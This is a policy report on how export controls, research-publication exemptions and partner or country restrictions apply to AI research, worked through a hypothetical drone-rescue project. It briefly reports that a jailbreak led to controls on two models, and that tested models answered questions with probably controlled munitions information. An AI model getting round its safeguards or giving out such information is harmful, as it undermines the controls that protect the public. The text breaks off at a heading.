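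1. Give the user a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. Make the examples of the object more alike by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network to detect the object from both sets of examples.
4. Find the object in geospatial images by matching its rotational pattern with the pattern in the examples.

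Commerce used a temporary category, created in 2012, for unlisted items that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada, and the only exception was for US government use. The deemed-export rule also applied. Akin Gump pointed out that a foreign programmer working in the United States on a visa now needed a licence to receive the source code, even if they had created the software.

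Items could stay in this category for one year, with two one-year extensions if the government had asked the relevant multilateral group to adopt the same control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) reports that the United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the pandemic prevented the group from formally convening in 2020. Commerce extended the control in January 2021, and again in January 2022 because the group's discussions in 2021 were too limited to deal with the proposal.

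The second extension ran until 6 January 2023. The software would then drop to EAR99, the lowest level of control, unless Commerce moved it to another entry or renewed the temporary one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a June 2026 copy of the list, still shows the entry with the 2023 date and no amendment after January 2022. The temporary control therefore appears to have lapsed after three years.

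The control was easy to avoid because it was so narrow. If a developer replaced the graphical interface with typed commands, the program would no longer meet the first criterion but could find tanks just as well. As Akin Gump noted, the control covered only the software and not the technology for developing, producing or using it, so an engineer could explain to a foreign colleague how to build a similar program. Developers outside the United States who worked without American software could continue as before.

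The entry was narrow, but parts of it were unclear. Commerce did not define "geospatial", and Akin Gump wondered whether the word might include laser scans from cars, footage from security cameras on buildings, or even a panoramic phone video with location data. If matching "rotational patterns" meant only recognising an object from different angles, most image-recognition software might meet that criterion. The firm had commercial clients who stood to lose from a broad reading, but the ambiguities are plain from the text.

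In return, the control left nearly everyone else unaffected. Most computer-vision researchers could check one criterion and see that their work was not covered, which the "computer vision" heading on the 2018 list of subfields would not have allowed. The forest drone's flight policy did not come close to meeting the definition. A program for spotting missing people in overhead images might have met it, if it had the interface, the adjustments and the matching step. The American university would then have needed a licence to share the program with any partner outside Canada, but could still have shared most other image-recognition software freely.

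### A computing threshold for model weights

In January 2025 Commerce tried a control that did not depend on purpose. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it applied to the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations. It also applied to some weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

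The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even those above the threshold. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo. The rule also required strict security for the most advanced American weights stored abroad.

A computing threshold is much easier to apply than a test of purpose. The developer can estimate the number of operations from its own records, and cannot lower the count by describing the model differently. The threshold would also have covered a general model that nobody designed for a weapon, which purpose-based tests tend to miss. But it would not have covered the forest drone. If the workstation that trained the racing drone Swift in 50 minutes had managed 100 trillion operations a second throughout, the total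 would have been 3 × 10¹⁷, about 300 million times smaller than the threshold.

Exempting models weaker than the best open ones was a sensible response to foreign availability, but the control would have covered fewer models each time a developer anywhere released a stronger open model.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, so the threshold never took effect in practice. SIPRI's 2026 account of how controls apply to trained models relies on the "specially designed" and "required" tests and on end-use rules, and contains no computing threshold.

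### China's catalogue of restricted technologies

China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad at all or may send only with a licence. In August 2020 it added several AI functions to the restricted part:

- recommending content to individuals by analysing data about them
- speech synthesis
- AI interfaces that recognise and interpret speech
- automatic scoring of spoken language
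- automatic marking of examination papers

The recommendation entry mattered immediately because the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok. The entry gave Beijing a say in whether a sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm.

These entries show that a government can name AI functions, such as marking examinations, in words a non-specialist understands. They also show that controls defined by function can have little to do with weapons, because most of the functions on this list are commercial. If a Chinese partner in the rescue project contributed a voice interface for directing the drone, that might need a Chinese licence. None of these five entries describes the policy that flies the drone through the trees, although China controls drones and some of their parts under separate rules.

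### Models made for no particular purpose

Suppose the two universities retrain their policy on thousands of random landscapes, so that it can fly almost any small drone through almost any clutter, and record from the start that it is for general use. The policy is now more useful to an army than the original because it needs less adaptation, but it is less likely to be controlled under the American tests, which exclude software that its developer made for no particular type of product. A foreign company could add explosives and target-recognition software, and the universities would still have passed every test of purpose.

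Defenders of these tests can reply that the company would be making a controlled item itself when it fitted the policy to a munition, and that the purpose becomes obvious at this integration stage. This reply works if the adaptation happens in a country that wants to prevent it. If the partner's government is the customer, nobody with authority over the weapon has any reason to refuse a licence.

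The closest real cases are Betaflight, the drone flight software, and Meta's Llama models. Both are general-purpose software that military users have adopted. Because anyone could download them, neither case shows that a stricter test of purpose would have helped.

General models can also produce information that would itself need a licence. The Law Reform Institute, an American research group, worked with a specialist in arms-export rules to test models from four leading US developers on several categories of the Munitions List. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports that every model answered straightforward questions with information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check that the information was correct. Since American law controls technical information based on its content,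 regardless of who or what wrote it, an answer can be controlled even if the model is not. The article argues that the company running a closed model is probably the exporter when a foreign user receives such an answer. It also concedes that companies cannot reliably classify answers as they are generated, and that blocking every doubtful subject would make the models much less useful.

SIPRI accepts that export controls cannot cover every widely useful model without seriously disrupting research and trade. It recommends that governments say which military uses of AI should trigger controls, publish how they interpret the two tests, and consider new entries for specific sensitive functions such as facial recognition. It also notes that states have no agreed rules on which military uses of AI deserve special restriction. Clearer tests would help honest exporters more than they would stop dishonest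 ones, because most transfers of models and data are intangible and authorities must find violations through methods such as audits using digital forensics.

An entry for the forest drone's most useful ability could set a measurable limit, such as flying above a certain speed through obstacles of a certain density without satellite positioning. Provided it did not include a "specially designed" test, it would apply to both general and specialised policies, whether trained by reinforcement learning or by imitation. But the limit would need frequent revision, since the top speeds researchers reported for such flights doubled between 2021 and 2025.

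## The exemption for research meant to be published

American export law exempts most research intended for publication, even if the results match an entry on the control list. The forest drone's trained policy probably falls under such an entry, but the American university could share it freely with its partner if both planned to release it. The exemption depends on whether researchers are free to publish a result, regardless of the training method or the result's uses.

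### The 1985 directive

The rule grew out of a Cold War dispute about Soviet access to American science. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

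Three years later, that finding formed the background to National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive keeps the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the funding agency must classify it, or make it officially secret. The agency has to consider classification before it awards the grant, so researchers usually know from the start whether they may talk about their work.

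The directive applies to both basic and applied research. It distinguishes them from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, whose results companies ordinarily keep to themselves.

The directive, which is still in force, forbids other restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". This is a large exception, because Congress can pass a new statute at any time. An early commentary, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. Agencies have also not always followed the policy. Restrictions on unclassified Pentagon research grew after the September 2001 attacks, and *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* (Aftergood, 2008) reports that the department had to order its agencies to stop imposing them.

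### What the regulation exempts

Section 734.8 of the dual-use regulations is a legal version of the policy. *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology and software that come out of this research are outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Unlike the directive, section 734.8 also applies to research without federal funding.

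The research qualifies for the exemption even if no journal ever accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), a manuscript submitted for publication already counts as published when its authors send it to a foreign co-author, editor or reviewer. Encryption software, however, can stay controlled after publication unless it meets further conditions.

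The exemption covers the results of the research but not its inputs. If a company lends the forest project controlled sensor software, the American university must still check whether it needs a licence before showing that software to its partner, even if every result will appear in a journal. The same applies to controlled equipment, according to *Resources for SRAs*, guidance from the University of South Florida.

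The State Department's arms regulations have a similar exemption, which matters if the project comes to involve something on the Munitions List, for example by training a swarm. It is narrower in that it covers only research at accredited universities in the United States. According to Oklahoma State University, the exemption does not apply if the researchers accept restrictions on publication, or if the government funds the work and imposes specific controls on access to the results.

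### How researchers lose the exemption

University compliance offices warn staff about the contract terms that most often end the exemption. The list in UTC's *Export Exclusions*, from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, includes:

- a ban on foreign participants
- a sponsor's right to approve publications
- any other limit on who may take part or see the results
- a private agreement between the researcher and the sponsor to hold back findings, even if the main contract does not mention it

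The last of these is easy to overlook because a professor who signs a sponsor's confidentiality form at a first meeting may end the exemption without the university knowing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) in California also tells its staff that they lose the exemption if they accept citizenship limits on who may join the team.

A sponsor may still read a draft to check that it does not reveal the sponsor's confidential information, and the researchers may temporarily delay publication to protect a patent. The research does not qualify for the exemption if the sponsor has the power to suppress the researchers' own findings.

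The regulation exempts slightly more research than the universities' lists indicate. Government-funded research with a specific security control, such as a limit on foreign participants, still qualifies if the researchers comply with the control and are free to publish the results. Research that loses the exemption because of a publication restriction regains it when the restriction expires.

Researchers can also end the exemption themselves, without any contract. Once they or their university decide to keep a result restricted or proprietary, BIS treats that result as subject to the regulations. They then have to check whether they need a licence, which depends on the control list, the destination and the recipient.

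### Europe, Britain and Australia

The EU and the UK exempt "basic scientific research" and technology already in the public domain. Their lists define basic scientific research as experimental or theoretical work done principally to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. An applied project doesn't meet this definition even if the researchers intend to publish all of it, and it qualifies for the public-domain exemption only once the work is public.

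In 2012, the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending a paper to an American journal. His team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 without settling whether the research was basic and therefore exempt.

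European universities often decide such cases using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Only the lowest steps normally count as basic research, and a drone that has flown through a real wood is well above them.

Australia's exemption is closer to that of the United States. Amendments that took effect in 2024 added an exception for fundamental research, whether basic or applied. It applies only if the researchers intend to disclose the results publicly, or if the results are of a kind ordinarily published or shared broadly. It does not apply if anyone has restricted disclosure for security or defence reasons.

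The American and Australian approach suits AI better. Most machine-learning papers report a method that performs better on some task, and two reviewers could easily disagree about whether that is a "specific practical aim". They would agree much more easily on whether a contract lets the sponsor block publication. The disadvantage is that this approach exempts applied projects with an obvious military use as long as their results can be published.

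### The reasoning behind it

The case for the exemption has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government gains little by denying a rival information that will soon be public.
2. Openness speeds up the home country's science, on which its security and prosperity partly depend.
3. Governments should therefore leave research meant for publication free.

The invented figures for the forest drone show how strong the first premise can be. In that example, the chance of a harmful transfer that the recipient could not replace was 1%, and the harm was £5 million. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over five years and the team will publish everything in a month. Even a control that caught every transfer would delay the recipient by only one month in sixty and avert about £830 of expected harm, so the £4,000 review would not be worthwhile. If the team never published the policy, the same review would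 avert £15,000 of expected harm.

But the premise takes the decision to publish for granted. Under the directive, classification determines whether a result should become public at all. That works only if the funding agency can recognise a dangerous project in advance and has the power to classify it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2026) proposes giving the heads of research agencies the authority to classify work as top secret. This would extend the directive's reliance on classification, but it would do little about research that no agency funds.

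The second premise is incomplete because openness also speeds up rivals' science. This was a smaller problem during the Cold War because Soviet and American scientists worked largely apart, and the Corson study called universities a minor source of leaks. But the directive warned that a bigger problem might develop as universities, government and industry worked together more closely. Today China can use a published AI method as quickly as the United States can, and nobody has measured which country gains more from the other's papers.

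### AI results that stay unpublished

The reasoning behind the exemption fits AI papers very well because so many are public before peer review, but it fits much less well when the valuable part of the work never appears in the paper.

Trained models are the clearest example. A paper can explain how a team trained a policy without including the weights, and another laboratory might need months to reproduce it. Swift's developers published a description of the racing drone's algorithms but withheld the full source code to guard against misuse. Under the American rule, withholding code for this reason takes it out of the exemption, whereas posting it online would have kept it exempt.

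Know-how and failed experiments raise a different problem. Under section 734.8, researchers count as intending to publish their results "to the extent that" they are free to do so without restriction. On that reading, advice on setting a reward is exempt if nothing stops the researchers from writing it down, even though nobody ever will. The exemption then covers such knowledge even though its first premise does not apply. A rule to close this gap would require officials to monitor conversations between colleagues, so it would be costly and largely unenforceable.

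Company research is usually proprietary, so it gets no exemption. But it is not necessarily controlled, because few entries on the list describe AI models. In November, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the January 2025 rule that included the computing threshold for model weights. Officials can still act against a particular model. Masnick (2026) reports in *export controls* that Anthropic shut down access to two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards.

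### Proposals to narrow the exemption

Most proposals in Congress in 2025 and 2026 would leave section 734.8 as it is and attach conditions to federal money. A researcher could then share a result lawfully and still lose a grant for doing so.

The broadest was the SAFE Research Act, which the House of Representatives added to its version of the 2026 defence bill. It would have denied federal grants to researchers with loosely defined "affiliations" with "hostile foreign entities". According to the American Institute of Physics, its sponsor, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued that such collaborations strengthen China's military at American taxpayers' expense. Negotiators dropped the act from the final text in December 2025 (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*).

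An amendment that Congress left out of the same bill would have applied to universities doing Pentagon-funded research related to items under dual-use controls, according to Mayer Brown. The universities would have had to identify the researchers involved, track what they did after leaving, and report to the Commerce Department any later work with designated foreign entities. The researchers would also have had to report on themselves for a set period.

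Negotiators also cut a House provision that would have barred lead researchers on defence projects from working with foreign entities of concern for three years. A proposal the year before would have set the period at ten years, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2024), but Congress did not adopt it. Tracking people makes sense because researchers take their tacit skills with them when they leave, but a university has no practical way to monitor someone who no longer works there. Researchers who expect years of reporting may also avoid defence projects.

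Lawmakers have continued to propose restrictions. A bill of September 2025 would end federal funding for fundamental research with any Chinese university that supports national defence. Another, which Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2026, would stop federally funded institutions from co-authoring papers or sharing data with organisations on US restricted lists, according to Asianet Newsable's *US lawmakers introduce bill to block China from federal research*. Funding agencies have also adopted their own bans on collaboration with certain partners. Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026) describes one of them.

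The White House has been less definite. In November 2025 its science office, OSTP, published *Notice of Request for Information; Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025). The last of its 13 questions was how to protect sensitive technologies and dual-use research while keeping the compliance burden on researchers low. Mayer Brown treats this as a sign that the rules may change, but the notice does not propose to narrow the exemption, and in another question the office invites complaints about unnecessary barriers to research. The office has not released the responses, but some respondents published their own. AIP found that these commonly supported fewer regulatory barriers and more consistent security standards. FAS also asked for rigorous cost-benefit analysis of existing and proposed measures.

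### The universities' reply

University leaders objected most strongly to the SAFE Research Act. AAU and APLU (2025), two associations of research universities, wrote that its definitions would cover any agreement with a university in China or another named country during the previous five years. That would include study-abroad programs, language courses and work with a former student who had gone home. In practice, they argued, American universities would have to end all such contact to keep their federal funding.

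They also defended joint papers, arguing that the bill would penalise scientists for papers written before the rule existed and leave Americans less able to see where China is ahead. Their strongest support comes from the Pentagon, which concluded in its August 2025 guidance that the benefits of open research for the researchers it funds "greatly outweigh any security benefit" of controlling fundamental research. The Pentagon is more persuasive on this point than universities that want to keep their partnerships, because it has good reason to worry about military leaks.

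AAP and STM (2025), which represent scientific publishers, objected that the bill treated joint publication as presumptive evidence of collaboration with a hostile entity. They also argued that the public record makes research traceable. The House committee's investigations support the claim about traceability, because the committee found its cases largely by searching published papers for authors and funders. If researchers stopped publishing with Chinese colleagues but kept talking to them, investigators would have less to search.

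These replies are convincing about papers but barely address unpublished data or models. The universities accept that some collaborations should be off limits. A rule limited to material that researchers choose to keep private would avoid most of the universities' objections because it would not affect co-authorship.

### Withheld results in cryptography

Researchers sometimes withhold results even when no law requires it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods.

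The government's involvement means "voluntary" is not entirely accurate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat". Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies appear to have continued it.

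Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the new ability to test codes in public, because the world is now choosing replacements for its old codes and needs to know which are sound.

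The two decisions are consistent because publishing a flaw in a proposed code helps designers reject it, while publishing a method for attacking a code in daily use helps attackers before defenders can replace it. The companies plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, so even a short delay is useful. The delay may not last, though. Two laboratories found weaknesses separately, which suggests a third could, and the companies say that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

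Export law treats the cautious choice of keeping methods private more strictly than publishing them. The companies gave up any claim to the exemption by making that choice, and the American list already covers some tools and technology for breaking codes, so they might need a licence to explain their methods to a trusted foreign expert. The regulation offers researchers one way to regain the exemption, by voluntarily submitting work to the government for review before publication. The work counts as intended for publication once they release it in line with that review.

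A team that withholds a drone policy cannot point to a date when release will be safe, because the world's forests cannot be replaced on a schedule the way codes can. Withholding the policy only delays others until they train something as good.

### What is exempt in the forest-drone project

Under the American rule, most of what the two universities would exchange is exempt. PPO is exempt because it is already public. The dual-use regulations also don't cover the joint paper, its drafts, or any code, simulator or flight data the universities intend to release with it. Conversations about that work are exempt too, as long as both teams are free to publish what they discuss. The drone and a listed thermal camera are not exempt, because they are goods.

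The trained policy is exempt if the universities are free to release it and have not decided to withhold it. It would lose the exemption if, for example, the researchers agreed to keep the weights for a start-up company, or to share them only with each other because an army might use them. The paper would stay exempt, since the decision affects only what they withhold. Before sending the withheld weights abroad, the American university would have to check the control list, the destination and the partner's intended use.

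If the American university signed a contract that let a drone manufacturer sponsoring the research approve publications, all the results under that contract would lose the exemption, including the drafts and the code.

The foreign partner may have more difficulty from the start. In Britain or the EU, a project to help rescuers find missing people would probably not count as basic research, because it has a specific practical aim. If any of the unpublished work matched an entry on the control list that applies to the partner, the partner would need to consider whether it needed a licence before emailing that work to the United States, even if a journal article was already planned.

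## Controls defined by partner, country and end use

The foreign partner in the forest-drone project could be a university that trains mountain rescuers or one that designs missiles. Controls based on the research method, the item's function or the plan to publish would treat the two much the same. Other rules apply regardless of subfield and depend on what the recipient will do with the work, which institution employs them, or which country that institution is in. American researchers face end-use rules in export law, and they face rules about institutions and countries mostly when they apply for grants.

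### Catch-all controls

A catch-all control requires a licence to export an item that is not on any control list if the exporter knows it is going to a prohibited use or user. Many states adopted such controls after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had built its weapons programmes partly from unlisted goods.

Under one American catch-all rule, an exporter needs a licence to send any item subject to the dual-use regulations if they know that someone in China, or in certain other countries, will use it to develop, make or operate a drone with a range of at least 300 km. They also need one if they know the item is for a drone in one of these countries but cannot find out its range. A separate rule on military users in China applies only to items the Commerce Department names, which now include some software for short-endurance drones.

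Under EU law, an exporter who is aware that an unlisted item is for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The authorities can also contact the exporter first. The definition of military use is fairly narrow and mostly covers building the item into listed military equipment or using it to make such equipment. A control policy for flying drones through forests would count if it were installed in an armed drone, but might not if soldiers ran it on a shop-bought drone to map a wood.

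The outcome then depends on what the researcher knows. American rules define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregards the facts or avoids learning them. Suppose the foreign partner emails to ask whether the drone would stay stable after dropping two kilograms in mid-flight. A rescue team might drop a medical kit, so the question proves nothing, but the American professor could not safely ignore it and would have to ask what the load was before sending the policy.

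This standard is hard for academics to apply because they know a partner's published work well but very little about its other contracts. The partner may not know enough either, as MI5 warned was the case for some of the British academics who contributed to CGTRI projects. The test also depends on what the exporter knew at the time of the transfer, so it does not cover a military use that a colleague finds later.

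Catch-all controls place very little burden on harmless projects. They also do not apply to published results, so in the forest-drone project they would matter mainly for private flight data and a withheld policy.

### The Section 1286 list

Researchers can avoid most of this guesswork by consulting a list of institutions. Section 1286 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 requires the Defense Department, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, to name foreign institutions whose activities make it more likely that American-funded research will reach people who should not have it.

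The list had less effect until Congress attached a funding ban to it in the defence act for fiscal 2025. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) explains that the Department of War may not fund a university's fundamental research in collaboration with a listed institution or anyone who works there. Congress has since extended the ban to fiscal 2026. An assistant secretary can waive it case by case, but only in the interests of national security. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* also applies the ban to research that uses a listed institution's equipment.

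The ban therefore covers the kind of research that export law exempts. Under separate Department of War guidance on funding decisions, however, a joint paper alone is not enough to deny a grant.

The Department of War's latest update, published on 23 July 2026, names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. The department says it has confirmed the problematic activities of all of them. The list gives only names, so a university cannot tell whether a partner was listed for weapons research, recruiting foreign scientists or something else. More than 25 of the institutions are new, according to the University of Illinois, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which led the 2025 project on high-speed drone flight.

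The Chinese entries include many universities that are strong in AI, such as Beihang, Fudan, Harbin Institute of Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China. Peking University and Zhejiang University are not listed, and Tsinghua University appears only through its Center for International Security and Strategy, which studies policy. In 2022 a team at Zhejiang flew ten palm-sized drones together through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning. An American professor with a Pentagon grant could work with that team without breaching the ban, but could not work with the Russian Academy of Sciences' marine biology centre in the Far East, which is on the list.

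### The 2026 university audits

On 17 August the Department of War (2026) ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with listed institutions and with organisations linked to "rebranded Confucius Institutes", the successors to a Chinese government programme for teaching language and culture. The universities had to check whether any sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, end problematic partnerships, and report by 31 August. Their eligibility for future federal research funding depended on compliance.

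The department did not name the universities, but an official gave the names to MeriTalk, a trade publication. Its article *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions* lists MIT, Harvard and Berkeley alongside much smaller institutions such as Drake and Bryant.

Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. The council had helped develop the first version of the list, according to CityNews' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), and Spreitzer said most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She feared universities would now be liable for partnerships that began before the list existed. Two unions, in a joint statement published by AFT,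 condemned the order for giving universities two weeks to investigate years of academic work.

The department announced the results on 19 October. Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reports that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" the relationships in question, with more than 80 "termination-related actions" in total, or about three per university. The total measures compliance but gives little information about security, because the department did not describe anything a partner had obtained or break the actions down by subject or size. Ending a dormant student exchange and closing a shared robotics laboratory might each count as one action.

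Some of the terminated partnerships were with institutions not on the list, and the department described those terminations as precautionary. A university gains little from defending one partnership and could lose its federal research funding if officials later disagree. A list backed by such a large penalty will therefore also affect partners that are not on it.

Global Times (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of coercing research institutions into "choosing sides" and undermining normal scientific cooperation. The ministry said the policy would weaken American science and promised unspecified "necessary measures" to protect Chinese institutions. A professor of virtual reality at Beijing Institute of Technology, which is on the list, told the newspaper that American partners had repeatedly ended joint work since the listing and that such partnerships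 were now extremely rare. Global Times is state-run and has an obvious interest in the story, but the professor describes what one would expect the funding ban to cause.

### The Wolf Amendment and the 2026 grants proposal

A country test needs no list of institutions. The best-known American example is the Wolf Amendment of 2011. It bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless Congress specifically authorises it. Congress has renewed the amendment in later spending acts. Recent versions also let NASA proceed if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that an activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology.

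The word "bilaterally" limits what the amendment covers. In 2013 NASA staff turned away Chinese scientists who had applied to attend a conference on distant planets at a NASA centre in California. Several astronomers announced a boycott, and Wolf wrote to NASA that his amendment did not cover such a conference. NASA let the Chinese scientists apply again.

The White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), now wants a similar rule for all federal grants. On 29 May 2026 OMB (2026) proposed a new section 200.220 of the grant regulations. Its central sentence says that recipients may not use federal funds to "support a bilateral or multilateral collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" if the other party is a "covered foreign country" or a "covered foreign entity". OMB presents this as a way to apply existing restrictions consistently, but the proposal is much wider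 than its model:

| | Wolf Amendment | Proposed section 200.220 |
|---|---|---|
| Funds | NASA and a few White House bodies | All federal grants and similar awards |
| Countries | China | Foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern", and countries under national-security sanctions or restrictions |
| Type of tie | Bilateral | Bilateral or multilateral |
| Exceptions | Authorised by Congress, or certified by the agency | Authorised by statute, or approved by the agency head as safe and in the national interest |

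A covered entity is one that is owned or controlled by a covered country, acts on that country's behalf, has ties to its military or intelligence services, or appears on certain federal lists. China's leading universities are public, so the ownership criterion would probably cover nearly all of them. The State Department also uses "country of particular concern" for governments it accuses of severe violations of religious freedom, and has applied the label to Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. The proposal does not specify whether it uses the term in the same sense.

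The ban would also cover travel and indirect costs, the share of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. Researchers could still collaborate using money from other sources, which would help a company or a well-endowed university more than a laboratory that depends on federal grants for its staff and equipment. A project with partners in Germany and China would lose its American federal funding, even though the Wolf Amendment might have allowed it.

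OMB's main evidence of risk is that Congress has already found such a risk at some agencies. This is a weak reason to extend the rule to every agency, because Congress chose those agencies and left out the rest. The Quincy Institute made a similar complaint. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) quotes its warning of a "near-complete decoupling" between American and Chinese science, and reports nearly 500,000 public comments on the wider package of grant rules. The Washington Post analysed a sample of 50,000 comments and found that at least 88% were opposed. The package also gives political appointees more say over grants, so many of the opponents may have had no view on China.

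As of early December 2026, section 200.220 is not in force, and OMB is barred from finalising it. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that a temporary spending act blocking the package passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and that President Trump signed it on 2 September. The act also blocks any "substantially similar" rule, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). The block runs only through 11 December.

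Congress would have to renew the block on OMB's proposed grants rule. Scientific societies are lobbying for renewal, as AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) shows. Meanwhile, the White House has requested another temporary spending act to last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January. Rosa DeLauro, who is in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final spending deal must stop the package, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). If the block lapsed before then, OMB could finalise the rule.

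### The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026

Private organisations also apply partner tests, because US sanctions law restricts the services they may provide to certain people and institutions. In March 2026 NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, announced in its author handbook that it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions.

Accounts differ on the scope of the first version. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) quotes a clause about the Specially Designated Nationals list, the strictest American sanctions list, and says 873 Chinese entities are on it. The News International's *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities* reports that the rule excluded Huawei and the chip-maker SMIC. Both companies face other American restrictions but are not on that list, so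 the original rule probably also used less severe lists.

In response, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers on 25 March to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it, and threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues. Chinese universities use such lists in judging researchers' careers. The Chinese Association of Automation followed on 26 March. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, a national federation of scientific societies, said it would stop funding trips to NeurIPS 2026 and would not count papers accepted there as representative work in its own evaluations.

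NeurIPS apologised the same day. It blamed a misunderstanding between its foundation and its lawyers, corrected the policy, and said it welcomed papers from "all compliant institutions and individuals".

The same mistake had occurred on a larger scale in 2003, when the US Treasury told IEEE, the main society of electrical engineers, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. The next year, the Treasury accepted that peer review and editing were exempt.

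A partner test achieves very little at this stage of research. A paper that a Chinese laboratory submits to an American conference brings knowledge to the United States, and its authors learn only what the reviewers tell them. The Chinese response, however, could have kept away a large share of the field's papers and reviewers. A conference that relies on volunteers from every country is also much easier to boycott than a government, which may be why this rule lasted days while the Section 1286 ban has lasted years.

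### Canada's two lists

Canada combines the partner test with a subject test. Since May 2024 its federal research councils, and the foundation that pays for research equipment, have refused a grant if both of these are true:

- the project would advance a sensitive technology area on a government list
- a researcher working on the grant has a current affiliation with, or receives money or other support from, an institution on a second list

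The list began with about 100 institutions in China, Iran and Russia, most of them Chinese, that the government considers close to military or state security bodies. Researchers have to declare that they have no such ties. A past affiliation does not disqualify them, so a scientist can give up an honorary post at a listed university and then apply.

One of the 11 technology areas, artificial intelligence and big data, includes six categories: AI chips, computer vision, data science, digital twins (detailed simulations of a real object or system), machine learning and natural language processing. Robotics and autonomous systems form a separate area, which includes uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles.

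The word "advance" narrows these categories. The government says it is not trying to cover projects that merely use a common technology, so a botanist who counts trees with ordinary image-recognition software should be unaffected. The forest-drone project would be covered because it aims to improve autonomous flight.

For most other subjects the combination works as intended. A historian or a marine biologist can keep a partner at a listed university, which the American ban would not allow on a Pentagon grant. But the categories are so broad that the subject test exempts little AI research. Nearly every paper at NeurIPS advances machine learning in some way, including work on medical scans or fairer lending, so for AI researchers Canada's rule in practice depends on the partner.

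### How the errors compare

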